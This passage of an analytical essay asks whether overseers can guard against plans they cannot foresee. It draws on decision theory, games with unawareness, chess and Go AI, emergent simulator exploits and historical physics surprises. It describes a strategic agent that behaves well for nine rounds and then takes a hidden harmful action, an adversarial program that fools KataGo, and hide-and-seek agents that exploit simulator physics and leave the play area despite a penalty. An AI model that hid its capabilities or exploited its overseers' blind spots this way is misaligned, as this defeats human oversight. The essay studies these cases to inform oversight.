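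The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility should get. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesians have the same problem, since Bayes' rule doesn't determine their starting probabilities. That is a fair defence of the theory, but the missing probability is the one an overseer most needs. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) shows how to work out the remaining probabilities once someone supplies the chance that a newly discovered link between an action and a result will operate. The method assumes that the results of different actions are independent. This is reasonable for groundwater pollution from fracking and fires from imported gas, but not for catching HIV from needles and from sex, since both risks depend on how common the virus is.

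The claim that the old ratios should always stay the same is also doubtful. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, describe someone who sees their partner enter their best friend's house on an evening when the partner had claimed to be working late, and concludes that the two are having an affair. Then another friend suggests that the pair may be planning a surprise birthday party. If the person had thought an affair four times as likely as an innocent friendship, reverse Bayesianism would keep the ratio at four to one. But the party would explain the lie, so an affair should now seem less likely relative to friendship.

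A defender can say that the person first adds the party to the list, keeping the ratios, and then learns something that alters them. Steele and Stefánsson find the second step unmotivated, because nothing has happened except that the person has thought of a party. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, divides the process differently. He holds that a theory has to describe how the list changes before it can describe how to extend the probabilities. Overseers will often be in the position of the worried partner. For example, a prison governor who hears about the forgotten drain under the laundry should reconsider why three prisoners have asked to work there.

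Schipper raises a different difficulty about people who aren't fully confident in their probabilities. Suppose Anna is 90 per cent confident in one set of probabilities and 10 per cent confident in another, and always acts on the set she trusts most. She then becomes aware of something new. The rule allows many revisions of the first set, and if she divides her 90 per cent equally among ten of them, each gets 9 per cent. If she considers only one revision of the second set, it keeps the full 10 per cent, and she now acts on it. So she may abandon her old ratios even though she followed the rule at every step. This can happen because she acts on only one set. If she averaged the sets according to her confidence in them, she would keep the old ratios.

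Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2025), in *Revising Beliefs in Light of Unforeseen Events*, tested how people revise their beliefs after a surprise. Participants did not depart systematically from reverse Bayesianism when parts of the old world remained after the surprise. When a complete change of regime was possible, they eventually abandoned their old model. An earlier account of the experiments, *Reverse Bayesianism*, adds that participants did not seem to expect an unknown event when it was reasonably unforeseeable. Together, these results suggest that people can adjust sensibly after a surprise but don't allow for one beforehand, which is a serious weakness if the first surprise does great harm.

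### Finding out by losing

Schipper (2021), in *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness*, models games in which some players have not conceived of every possibility and others can profit from what they have missed. In the simplest example, a principal can do a job herself or delegate it to an agent. She believes the agent would have two possible actions, but he has a third. Suppose doing the job herself is worth 4 to her, and either of the actions she knows about would give her 6 and him 5, so she delegates. The agent takes the third action, which gives her 0 and him 10.

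The principal reasoned correctly, but from an incomplete list of actions. She has now seen the third action, so she does the job herself if the game is played again. Game theorists often think of an equilibrium as the point where players have learned what to expect and have no reason to change. Schipper argues that the first round can't be an equilibrium in this sense, because playing it changes which actions the principal knows about. He distinguishes learning, which removes possibilities from a player's list, from discovery, which adds them. He calls a game "self-confirming" when nobody discovers anything new by playing it, as in the second round of the delegation game.

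In another of Schipper's examples, each player is unaware of something the other could do. The agent still has his harmful third action, and the principal has an extra move that she could make after he has done the job properly. She might, for instance, know a customer who would pay them both very well for the finished work. The agent has never thought of this customer, so he takes the harmful action. The principal discovers it and stops delegating, so the agent never finishes a job properly and never learns about the customer, although both of them would have been better off if he had. Telling him would solve the problem, but the principal has no way to do so in this game.

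The same game can also turn out without harm to the principal. If the agent does the job properly the first time by mistake, he discovers the customer. From then on honest work pays him better than the harmful action, so he never takes it. The principal goes on delegating and never finds out that he could have hurt her. She can't learn about his abilities from her good experience, because it comes from his incentives. If the customer went away, she would be back in the first game without knowing it.

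Schipper assumes that players care only about the current round, so his agent takes the harmful third action as soon as it benefits him. An agent who planned ahead could do better by waiting. Suppose the simple delegation game lasts ten rounds and the agent earns nothing when the principal does the job herself. Taking the third action at once gives him 10 in total, because the principal does the job herself from then on. Behaving well for nine rounds and taking it in the tenth gives him 55. So nine good rounds would be no evidence that the third action doesn't exist.

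With these payoffs, the principal is better off with the patient agent. She gets 54 over the ten rounds, compared with 36 if he exploits her at once and 40 if she never delegates. But suppose she loses 1,000 when the agent takes the third action. Nine good rounds would not make up for that, and if the loss ruins her, she cannot use what she has discovered in a later round. Schipper proves that in every finite game of this type, a series of rounds with rational players can lead to a self-confirming game. The result does not limit how much the players lose along the way, and it assumes that they can play again. If the harm would prevent another round, the principal has to protect herself before she knows what the third action is.

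### Suspecting that something is missing

Nobody can know which possibility they have failed to consider, but they can suspect that there is one. Dekel and colleagues think it quite plausible that Watson knows there is something he is unaware of. One way to act on this suspicion is to add a catch-all, such as "something else", to the list of possibilities. In an example from Schipper's 2025 paper, someone who has seen red and blue balls drawn from an urn might give red a probability of 1/2, blue 1/4 and "a new colour" 1/4. When a green ball appears, they can divide the 1/4 for "a new colour" between green and colours they still haven't seen, without changing the probabilities of red and blue.

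The catch-all works well for the urn because a green ball is much like a red one. The principal could give "some other action" a probability of 10 per cent, but to decide whether to delegate she also needs to know how much harm the action would do her. Choosing the probability is a difficult statistical problem, and the harm may be even harder to guess. She can sometimes avoid estimating either by limiting what she could lose, for example by delegating only small jobs or not giving the agent access to her savings.

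She can also treat other people's behaviour as evidence. In the earlier example of the firm's sale, suppose the lawsuit and the innovation each have a 50% chance of happening. The owner, who knows only about the lawsuit, values a share at $90. The buyer, who knows only about the innovation, values it at $110. Both are eager to trade at $100. But each believes the other has thought of neither event and values the share at $100, so each expects to gain $10 and the other to gain nothing.

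Economists call this speculative trade, because it arises only from differences in information or awareness. In standard models where everyone's beliefs have the same starting point, it can't happen between rational people who know that they both want to trade, since each would ask why the other was willing. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper showed in *Unawareness, Beliefs, and Speculative Trade* (2013) that unawareness makes it possible. They also proved that the two sides can't both expect to gain strictly while each is certain that the other expects this too, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on.

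That limit suggests a test. Suppose each side must pay a fee of $1 a share. The owner still expects to gain $9 but thinks the buyer would now lose $1. If the buyer agrees anyway, the owner should suspect that the buyer has thought of something the owner hasn't. The principal can reason the same way about her agent. If the actions she knows about would pay him 5 and he offers her 8 for the job, her list is probably missing something. A clever agent would hide his eagerness, so the absence of such an offer is only weak evidence that her list is complete.

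George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) shows how far this kind of suspicion can go. Sellers of used cars know how good their cars are, and buyers don't. Suppose the cars' values to their owners are spread evenly between $0 and $2,000, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. At a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. Those cars are worth $500 on average to their owners and $750 to a buyer, so a sensible buyer refuses. The same reasoning applies at every lower price, so no cars are sold, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

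Akerlof's buyers face a known unknown, since they know that the car may be bad. But they don't need a list of possible faults to reason that owners of bad cars are keener to sell, so someone who can't name the danger can sometimes use the same reasoning. The drawback is also the same, because a principal who turns away every willing agent will never be cheated but will lose all the work that honest agents would have done.

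The better-informed side of a contract can choose what to reveal. Emel Filiz-Ozbay's *Incorporating Unawareness into Contract Theory* (2012) studies an insurer who knows of risks that a customer has never considered. Mentioning a risk in the policy makes the customer aware of it, and in some equilibria the insurer deliberately leaves some risks out. *Incentives for Unawareness* (2012), by Ernst-Ludwig von Thadden and Xiaojian Zhao, looks at workers who don't realise that they have a choice about some part of the job. An employer who points out the choice may get better decisions, but then has to design the pay so that workers choose well, and it is sometimes cheaper to say nothing.

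Sarah Auster found a similar trade-off in *Asymmetric Awareness and Moral Hazard* (2013). In Auster's model, the employer can either exploit what a worker hasn't foreseen or mention an event in the contract and use it to judge the worker's effort. The employer's best contract mentions events that are unlikely but reveal a lot about effort. So even a long contract that includes some remote possibilities may still omit others.

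A customer who suspects that a policy leaves something out can't ask about a risk they have never thought of, but they can ask a rival insurer why its policy is better. Filiz-Ozbay found that competition between insurers who know about the same risks makes customers more aware of those risks. Competition protects customers this way only if at least one insurer gains by telling them about a risk.

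## Games with known rules

Chess players all know the same rules, so an opponent can't surprise them with a legal move they had never heard of, the way the casino did with 00. But some consequences of the rules are too remote for anyone to work out at the board. A player who can look one up knows something the opponent doesn't, even if both could in principle have derived it, so players can differ in knowledge as well as in thinking power.

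### Endgame databases

A chess endgame database, or tablebase, covers every position with certain small sets of pieces and gives the result of perfect play from each. The program that builds it works backwards from checkmate. It first marks every checkmate, then every position in which a player can give checkmate on the next move, then every position in which all the opponent's moves lead to one of those, and so on. When it finds nothing more to mark, the remaining positions are draws. A capture leads to a position with fewer pieces, so the builders must finish the smaller databases first. The seven-piece database, kings included, covers about 424 trillion positions, according to Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete*.

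Some of the forced wins in these databases take hundreds of moves. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) gives the longest as 115 moves with five pieces, 262 with six and 549 with seven. The longest eight-piece win that the physicist Marc Bourzutschky had found was 584 moves, though people had speculated that the record would pass 1,000. His figure counts the moves to checkmate or to the first capture or promotion that keeps the win, and by that count the seven-piece record is 517.

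Strong players can understand very little of these moves. The Dutch chess writer Tim Krabbé said of the 262-move win that a grandmaster understands it no better than someone who learned chess yesterday. *Adventures with endgame tablebases* follows a 90-move solution in which 77 of White's moves are the only correct ones. Three times the white king steps back from e2 to d1, for no reason that the article's author can see. Chess engines, which play far better than any human, can miss such wins too. In ChessBase's *Cooks and finds with 8 piece tablebases*, an engine without the larger database rates Black as only slightly better in a position that Black can win in 273 moves.

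A player who watched the first 200 moves of the 262-move win would have little reason to think the moves were achieving anything. Chess therefore contains plans that an expert would not recognise as good even after seeing most of them, as strong uncontainability requires. This is surprising because the rules of chess limit play so firmly that such plans seemed unlikely.

A reasoner with unlimited computing power could work out the whole database from the rules, so this could still be called a gap in thinking power. For real players, the difference between lacking thinking power and lacking information is less clear. A beginner with the database on a phone could win one of these endings against a world champion without it, and wouldn't need to think at all. Another hour at the board wouldn't help the champion much because the champion, like the tourist, needs to get the missing information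 from somewhere.

Most of the record wins are useless in practice because tournament rules let a player claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The seven-piece record takes 517 moves to reach its first capture. Other discoveries would have mattered greatly to the players at the time. Lichess' *Op1* describes an ending from the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov. Analysts took about thirty years to establish that Black had only one drawing move, a bishop move into the corner. Those analysts at least knew what to look for. In a 2000 game between Peter Leko and Alexander Beliavsky, White could have won a type of ending that players normally expect to be drawn, so a player who trusted the general rule would have had no reason to look for the win.

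A game of chess starts with 32 pieces, and nobody has a complete database even for positions with eight, of which there are about 38 thousand trillion. So the first premise of the five-step argument, that the domain contains unknown facts, is true of chess, though it doesn't follow that any player can find the useful ones.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, given the rules but no human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside the program for ideas that human players lacked, then tried to teach those ideas to four of the world's best players.

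AlphaZero's neural network turns each chess position into long lists of numbers. The researchers assumed that a chess idea corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers, with positions where the idea is more prominent lying further along it. They searched for directions along which AlphaZero's preferred line of play was further along at every step than lines it had examined and rejected, or less far along at every step if the plan was to avoid something. They also favoured directions that used as few of the numbers as possible, to leave out irrelevant detail.

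Many of the directions found this way stand for familiar ideas, or for quirks of a single position. The researchers used several filters to remove them:

- They began with positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, so that the ideas would be ones it had learned late in training.
- They tested whether each idea could be taught to a program. They took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move less than a fifth of the time, trained it on examples of the idea and tested it on new ones. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
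- They tried to reconstruct each remaining direction from patterns in grandmasters' games and then from patterns in AlphaZero's own games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave the better reconstruction, which removed another 27.1 per cent.

In one of the ideas that survived, AlphaZero moves a bishop to g5, where Black can attack it with a pawn, and then retreats it to e3. The grandmaster who saw the position moved the bishop straight to e3, a natural developing move. The detour lets Black advance the pawn, which seems to be all it achieves, but the advance weakens the black king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and have the better position. If the pawn had not advanced, the same sacrifice would lose.

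The grandmasters were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, an article on Lichess. Each first tried puzzles based on three or four of the ideas, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. Nobody gave them a name or an explanation for any idea. Three grandmasters' scores out of 12 rose from 0 to 5, from 4 to 7 and from 3 to 5, and the fourth's went from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Together they solved 25 per cent of the puzzles before studying the solutions and 47 per cent afterwards. They did better on eight of the thirteen ideas, the same on three and worse on two.

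Schut and colleagues acknowledge that, with only four players, the result is a proof of concept. The second set of puzzles may have been easier. The grandmasters may also have learned to look for odd moves, though players at this level do that anyway. A comparison group of grandmasters who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games would have helped to settle this, but the researchers made that comparison only for the student program.

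Even so, the study makes it likely that the best human players could close some of the gap with AlphaZero by studying examples. The grandmasters called the ideas "clever" and "very nice" once they had seen them, so these plans are more like the river water than the air conditioner. But the researchers chose ideas that a program could learn quickly from a few examples, so the scores don't show how much of what AlphaZero knows is beyond human learners. The researchers also had to extract the ideas first, which they could do because they had full access to the network.

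### A blind spot in a superhuman Go program

In one Go experiment, the stronger player was the one missing knowledge. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself and is far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo.

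The adversary played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo, and could query the copy for its replies while planning moves. The first version won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After the researchers blocked this tactic, a new version found a better one. The new version lets KataGo build a large ring of stones, then gradually surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the stones.

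When KataGo examined 4,096 possibilities before each move, enough to make it much stronger than the best humans, the adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games. At ten million possibilities a move, the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games. A search that large takes more than an hour a move on a good home computer, so searching more is not a practical defence. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs.

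Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and learned to set the trap. Playing without a computer's help, Pelrine won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Others have since used the trap against several other leading programs. Enthusiasts and professionals had been playing KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

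Calling a program "unaware" may stretch the word, since KataGo has no list of possibilities for anyone to inspect. But its estimates look like those of the tourist at the roulette table. It gives itself a high chance of winning because its calculation leaves out the danger, and the mistake becomes clear when it loses. Unlike the tourist, KataGo doesn't learn from the loss, because its network stays fixed between games unless somebody retrains it.

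Retraining has helped less than one might expect. In December 2022 KataGo's developers began to include a few ring positions in its practice games, and in time the original adversary almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47 per cent of games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 possibilities a move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

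- The first was KataGo's own continued training on ring positions. A new adversary won 56 per cent of games against the version of May 2024, even when KataGo examined 65,536 possibilities a move. Another adversary found an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and won 91 per cent of games against an earlier version that searched less.
- The second was an arms race of nine rounds, in which KataGo trained against each new adversary in turn. It learned to beat all the earlier ones. The researchers then trained a fresh adversary with less than 5 per cent of the computing power used for the defence, and it won 81 per cent of games at 512 possibilities a move.
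- The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, a vision transformer. Ring attacks beat that too.

The new rings differed from the old in size, position and the stones inside them. Humans find these differences subtle and can defend against all the rings about equally easily. KataGo learned to handle the examples it was shown but did not learn the general idea, which a novice can pick up from a short explanation.

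The adversary had the large advantage of practising against a copy that never changed. A human champion who had lost one ring would watch for the next. But the result still confirms that an agent needn't be smarter overall to have a plan the other side can't foresee. It also means that overseers may know things a more capable system has missed, although someone else could use the same gap to make the system fail.

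### How big a head start is worth

Odds chess, in which the stronger player starts without one of their pieces, helps to show how much skill is worth when neither player has hidden information. Leela Chess Zero, a free engine inspired by AlphaZero, has versions that specialise in playing without a knight, a rook or the queen. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that playing the best moves matters much less at odds than keeping up the tension, so the engine often has to accept an even worse position to create chances.

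An extra knight is a decisive advantage between two strong humans. Yet in 2024 Leela started without one of its knights and beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses in games of fifteen minutes a side plus ten seconds a move (Leela Chess Zero, *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games*, 2024). More time helps the human. Another grandmaster, Liang, lost six and drew four of ten games at three minutes plus two seconds a move, but won one and drew three of the match's other four games (Leela Chess Zero, *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin*, 2025). In a match where each player had hours to think, the grandmaster Joel Benjamin led 4–3 before the last game, according to a post quoted in Blass's *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025).

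*Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that Leela, starting without a rook, also beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, by 9.5 to 4.5, even though Nakamura had the first move in eight of the fourteen games. In slower games a rook is worth more. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes 31 rook-odds games in which the humans had ninety minutes each plus thirty seconds a move. Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. The humans' average rating was 2166, well below the 2400 or so of an international master, the title below grandmaster. They needed an accuracy score of at least 97 per cent, as measured by another engine, in every game they won, and some lost with scores above 90. From these games, the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who helps run the bots, estimates that a player in a slow game needs a rating of about 2400 to break even with an extra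 rook and 2600 with an extra knight.

By December 2025, a human needed to be close to international master strength to break even at blitz against Leela without its queen. In early 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to beat a version that gives up its queen for the opponent's knight. International masters, grandmasters and one well-known streamer played more than 400 games at three minutes plus a second a move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that only Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is above 2700, finished ahead, by 20 to 14. Kaufman expects Leela's results to get noticeably worse with every minute added to the clock, and a strong player with enough time should win with an extra queen.

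These matches mainly measure thinking power. In Jerusalem, Leela won through complicated tactics that master-level players can usually spot with enough time. The matches suggest that a large enough head start and enough time can make up for much weaker play, though people will set the head start too low if they base it on what would decide a game between humans.

Knowing a fact that an opponent doesn't can overcome a larger head start than better play can. Pelrine used his knowledge of the rings to beat KataGo even after giving it nine extra stones at the start. According to Wang and colleagues, a human professional with that head start would win virtually every game against any opponent, human or machine.

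### Agents that surfed on boxes

In chess and Go, players can only make legal moves. A simulated physical world allows many more kinds of action, and even the people who write its rules can miss what those rules permit. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI had two teams of simulated agents play hide-and-seek in a world with walls, movable boxes and ramps. The hiders earned a point when all of them were hidden and lost one when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' rewards were the reverse. The seekers couldn't move at first, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Either team could lock an object in place so the other team couldn't move it. The agents got no direct reward for using the objects.

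At first the hiders just ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes and lock them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to push ramps against the shelters and jump in. After only 10 million more, the hiders learned to counter this by moving the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there before building.

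The researchers expected the contest to end at this point, because the seekers seemed to have lost their only tool. But after about 380 million games in total, the seekers began bringing a box to one of the locked ramps, climbing onto the box and riding it across the floor to the shelter. This "surfing", as the researchers called it, worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, so an agent that held on to the box beneath it moved the box too. The hiders eventually responded by locking all the boxes before they built their shelter.

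The researchers chose the rule that made surfing possible, and they could have worked out what it allowed. They had no reason to try, since it is easy to write a rule for walking without thinking about someone standing on a box. The agents didn't need a reason, because they tried things at random and training strengthened whatever happened to bring a reward. Over hundreds of millions of games, this could lead them to a consequence that nobody had considered.

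The researchers had failed to predict the surfing, but they could recognise and explain it once they saw it. It did no harm, and they could have removed it by changing a rule. Baker and colleagues report other surprises, such as agents becoming very good at exploiting small inaccuracies in the simulated physics. Some hiders escaped by running out of the play area behind a shield of boxes, although the researchers had set a ten-point penalty for going too far outside it.

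## Physical effects that experts had missed

The researchers at OpenAI wrote the physics of their hide-and-seek world and still didn't foresee that agents could ride on boxes. People had to discover the physics of the real world, so they can be ignorant of it in two ways. They may not know a law, like the medieval householder who can't see why an air conditioner would cool anything. Or they may know the law but not what it implies for a particular device. Physicists have discovered many laws since the 11th century. Working out what those laws imply for every device is harder, because there are so many possible devices and the full calculation for most of them is far too long to do. The experts in the cases below knew the basic laws but were still badly wrong about a device.

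### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States set off a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test called Castle Bravo. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the designers expected it to release between 4 and 8 megatons (million tons of TNT), with 6 as their best guess. It released 15, two and a half times that guess. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the prediction as 6 to 7 megatons. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated nearby islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

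The usual explanation is that the designers didn't realise that one form of the lithium in the bomb would act as fuel. The bomb's solid fuel combined lithium with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. When a neutron hits a nucleus of lithium-6, it produces tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen, which fuses easily with deuterium and releases a great deal of energy. But only 40 per cent of the lithium was lithium-6, as Brookings' *Castle Bravo* notes. The other 60 per cent was lithium-7, which the designers assumed wouldn't react, according to Restricted Data, a blog on the history of nuclear weapons. But a fast neutron can split lithium-7 into helium and tritium, leaving a slower neutron that can make more tritium from lithium-6.

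That explanation is probably wrong, though it would have been a perfect example of a missing fact. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, call it false. They work at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Calculations with its modern computer codes indicate that lithium-7 added little to the explosion, and a colleague at Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, got similar results with Livermore's codes. Bates and Chadwick suspect some other fault in the 1954 calculations, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave under extreme conditions, but they think the real reason may never be fully understood. Their article gives the results of the new calculations without the details, so outsiders can't check them. Still, calculations from two laboratories are better evidence than a story that people have mostly repeated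 from one another.

The story was easy to believe because physicists knew very little about lithium-7 at the time. One of the first published estimates of how readily fast neutrons make tritium from it appeared on the day of the test. By July, Los Alamos had a figure more than six times as high, close to the modern one. So the designers did lack important knowledge, and physicists filled the gap a few months after a surprise that seemed to need explaining.

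Writers on risk have since used Bravo as a standard example of a model that left something out. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), an article about legal attempts to stop a particle collider, takes the example from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg and repeats the lithium-7 account. The model was certainly wrong, but if the fault lay in the equations for materials, the designers may have known those equations were unreliable and allowed too little margin for error. Bravo is therefore good evidence that experts can set their range of outcomes too narrow, but weaker evidence that they had failed to think of something. The 15-megaton yield was also unplanned, and nobody used the designers' mistake against them.

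### Farm Hall

The Allies had planned the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, but it surprised German nuclear experts. In the summer of 1945, the Allies were holding ten German nuclear scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house, and secretly recording their conversations. They included Otto Hahn, who had discovered nuclear fission, and Werner Heisenberg, a leading theorist in the German uranium project. On 6 August a British officer told Hahn about Hiroshima, and Hahn told the others at dinner. Their first reaction was denial, according to KIAS Horizon's *1945년 독일 과학자들이 원폭 투하 소식을 들었을 때* (2022), a Korean article. They had not managed to build a bomb and found it hard to believe that the Allies had.

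Heisenberg's doubts were partly about how much uranium a bomb would need. When a uranium-235 nucleus splits, it releases two or three neutrons, which can split other nuclei. In a small lump, too many neutrons escape through the surface and the chain reaction dies out. The smallest amount of uranium that keeps the reaction going is the critical mass.

That evening Heisenberg explained the problem to Hahn with a rough calculation. If the number of neutrons doubles at each step, it takes about 80 steps to split enough nuclei for a large explosion, since 2 to the power of 80 is about a million billion billion. A neutron travels roughly 6 centimetres between collisions and changes direction at each one, so after 80 steps its typical distance from its starting point is 6 centimetres times the square root of 80, or about 54 centimetres. Heisenberg took this as the radius of the lump. A uranium sphere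 of that size would weigh about 12 tonnes, though Hahn came away from the conversation with a figure of two tons.

Heisenberg wrongly assumed that the lump had to be big enough to hold a typical neutron's path through all 80 steps. A bomb can lose many neutrons, as long as each fission causes more than one further fission on average. A bare sphere with a radius of about 8.5 centimetres, weighing around 50 kilograms, is enough. Heisenberg's radius was about six times too large, which made the weight some 250 times too large.

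Correcting this required no new physical law. Heisenberg remarked the same evening that if the Allies had made the bomb with uranium-235, the Germans ought to be able to work out properly how it was done, and about a week later he gave the other prisoners a lecture with a much better calculation. The news from Hiroshima contained almost no physics, but he learned from it that an answer existed and was worth looking for. An overseer who learns only that an agent's plan has worked may be able to work out the rest quite quickly, but too late to stop the plan.

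Historians disagree about what the Farm Hall calculation implies about Heisenberg's understanding of the bomb during the war. Paul Lawrence Rose argued that Heisenberg had misunderstood it all along, though others have disputed Rose's reading of the physics. Klaus Gottstein summarises a view much kinder to Heisenberg, in which he found that a bomb was possible in principle but would take an enormous industrial effort, so he refrained from calculating a precise critical mass and was relieved not to face a moral decision about building one. Hahn's question to Heisenberg complicates both accounts, because he asked why Heisenberg had previously told him that 50 kilograms would be enough. That figure is about right, so Heisenberg may once have had a better estimate, or may have repeated one he hadn't worked out.

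The transcripts can't settle the matter. *The elusive truth of Farm Hall*, in Physics Today, explains that the Allies transcribed only the parts they thought important, reused the discs, and kept only an English translation of most passages, so a reader can't hear whether Heisenberg was confident, defensive or thinking aloud.

Whatever Heisenberg knew, the critical mass was a known unknown, because the Germans had asked how much uranium a bomb needed. That evening Heisenberg said they didn't know even the order of magnitude. They were like the gambler who had thought of 00 and ruled it out. The missing number also doesn't explain all of the Allies' advantage. According to German History in Documents and Images, the German researchers told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, in June 1942 that they would need at least three to five years to build a bomb with the resources they had. Knowing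 the correct critical mass would have made the project look more feasible, but Germany would still have had to build the factories to separate the uranium.

### A circuit and a radio that nobody designed

The clearest case of a missed physical effect comes from an experiment by Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, on a computer chip made of small cells that software can rewire. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes how a program searched for a way to wire 100 of these cells to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. The circuit was supposed to output one steady voltage for the first tone and a different one for the second.

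This would be easy with a clock to time the signal, but Thompson didn't provide one. Each cell responds in a few billionths of a second, while the slower tone takes a thousandth of a second to repeat. Many people thought the cells alone were too fast to time such a slow signal.

The program imitated natural selection. It began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits, each specifying one way to wire the cells. It loaded each string onto the real chip, played the two tones for five seconds in total and scored the result. It then made a new set of 50 by keeping the best string and combining and slightly altering others, favouring high scorers. After 220 rounds, the best circuit did little more than copy its input. After 2,550, the output waveforms "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer", as Thompson put it. By about round 4,100, the circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.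 The experiment ran for 5,000 rounds over two to three weeks.

Thompson then looked for the parts that mattered by fixing cells at a constant value, one after another, and checking whether the circuit got worse. Only 32 of the 100 cells were necessary. Some of those 32 had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson fixed them. Fixing one of them made the circuit much worse, even though that cell's output was not connected to anything. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply wiring or through electromagnetic fields. Makers of memory chips have had trouble with a similar effect, in which using one row of cells disturbs the next.

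In later tests, nothing in the circuit appeared to change while the input was high, but within 200 billionths of a second after the input dropped, the output reflected how long it had been high. The circuit didn't work when simulated on a computer or rebuilt from separate chips. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), say the timing may have depended on parasitic capacitance, the small amount of charge that wiring and components store whether or not the designer wants them to.

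When Thompson moved the best circuit to a different part of the same chip, its score fell by only about 7 per cent, although people who retell this story sometimes say that it failed completely on any other piece of silicon. Another circuit from the final population was almost perfect in the new place, and 100 more rounds of selection restored perfect performance. Temperature did affect the circuit, which worked across the range of about ten degrees that the chip had gone through during the experiment but began to make mistakes when the chip was hotter or colder.

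Bird and Layzell describe an experiment in which Layzell wanted a program to connect ten transistors into an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal. It had to run at 25 kHz without the capacitors that engineers normally use for timing. Half of the 20 attempts succeeded. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They were in effect radios, although nobody had asked for a radio or supplied the usual parts. They used the metal tracks on the circuit board as an aerial, picking up radio signals from nearby computers and amplifying them. Those signals happened to be steady enough during the short test to earn a good score.

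Thompson explains why a human engineer would be unlikely to find such circuits. To design one on paper, the engineer would have to calculate the electrical and magnetic interactions of every piece of metal and silicon at every stage. Engineers avoid this by dividing a device into parts, limiting how the parts can affect one another, and thinking about each part separately. They treat a cell as a "logic gate" that is either on or off, and ignore its stray effects on its neighbours. This makes complicated chips possible, but an engineer who checks a design in those terms will overlook anything that works through the stray effects.

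Like the hide-and-seek agents, the search program found these effects by trial and error, with no information about capacitance or radio. It exploited facts that its makers had missed, though it had no beliefs and harmed nobody. The experimenters had never considered the decisive fact, whereas the German physicists had considered theirs and dismissed it. Layzell had no reason to list "the circuit receives a signal from the computer next to it" among the ways to pass a test for oscillators. Since an unguided search could find such effects in a few weeks, an agent that also understood electronics might find them faster if it could experiment on the hardware.

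### What known physics rules out

All of these surprises obeyed the known laws of physics, which supports a serious objection to the argument from unknown facts. No plan can break the limits those laws set, however clever its author, so an overseer can rely on those limits even against plans the overseer has not thought of.

Conservation of energy is one such limit. A machine whose only energy source is a one-kilowatt-hour battery can raise a one-tonne load by at most 367 metres. This applies to a crane, a rocket and a machine that nobody has invented. The speed of light is another limit. London and New York are about 5,570 kilometres apart, so a signal between them takes at least about 19 milliseconds. An overseer who needs to cut the connection before a message arrives has at least that long.

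A third example is that chemistry cannot turn lead into gold. An atom of lead has 82 protons in its nucleus and an atom of gold has 79. Knocking protons out takes millions of electronvolts, while chemical reactions only rearrange the electrons around the nucleus and involve a few electronvolts per atom, so no alchemist's recipe could have worked. Such a limit may still leave another way to the same result, as particle accelerators have turned lead into gold in minute amounts.

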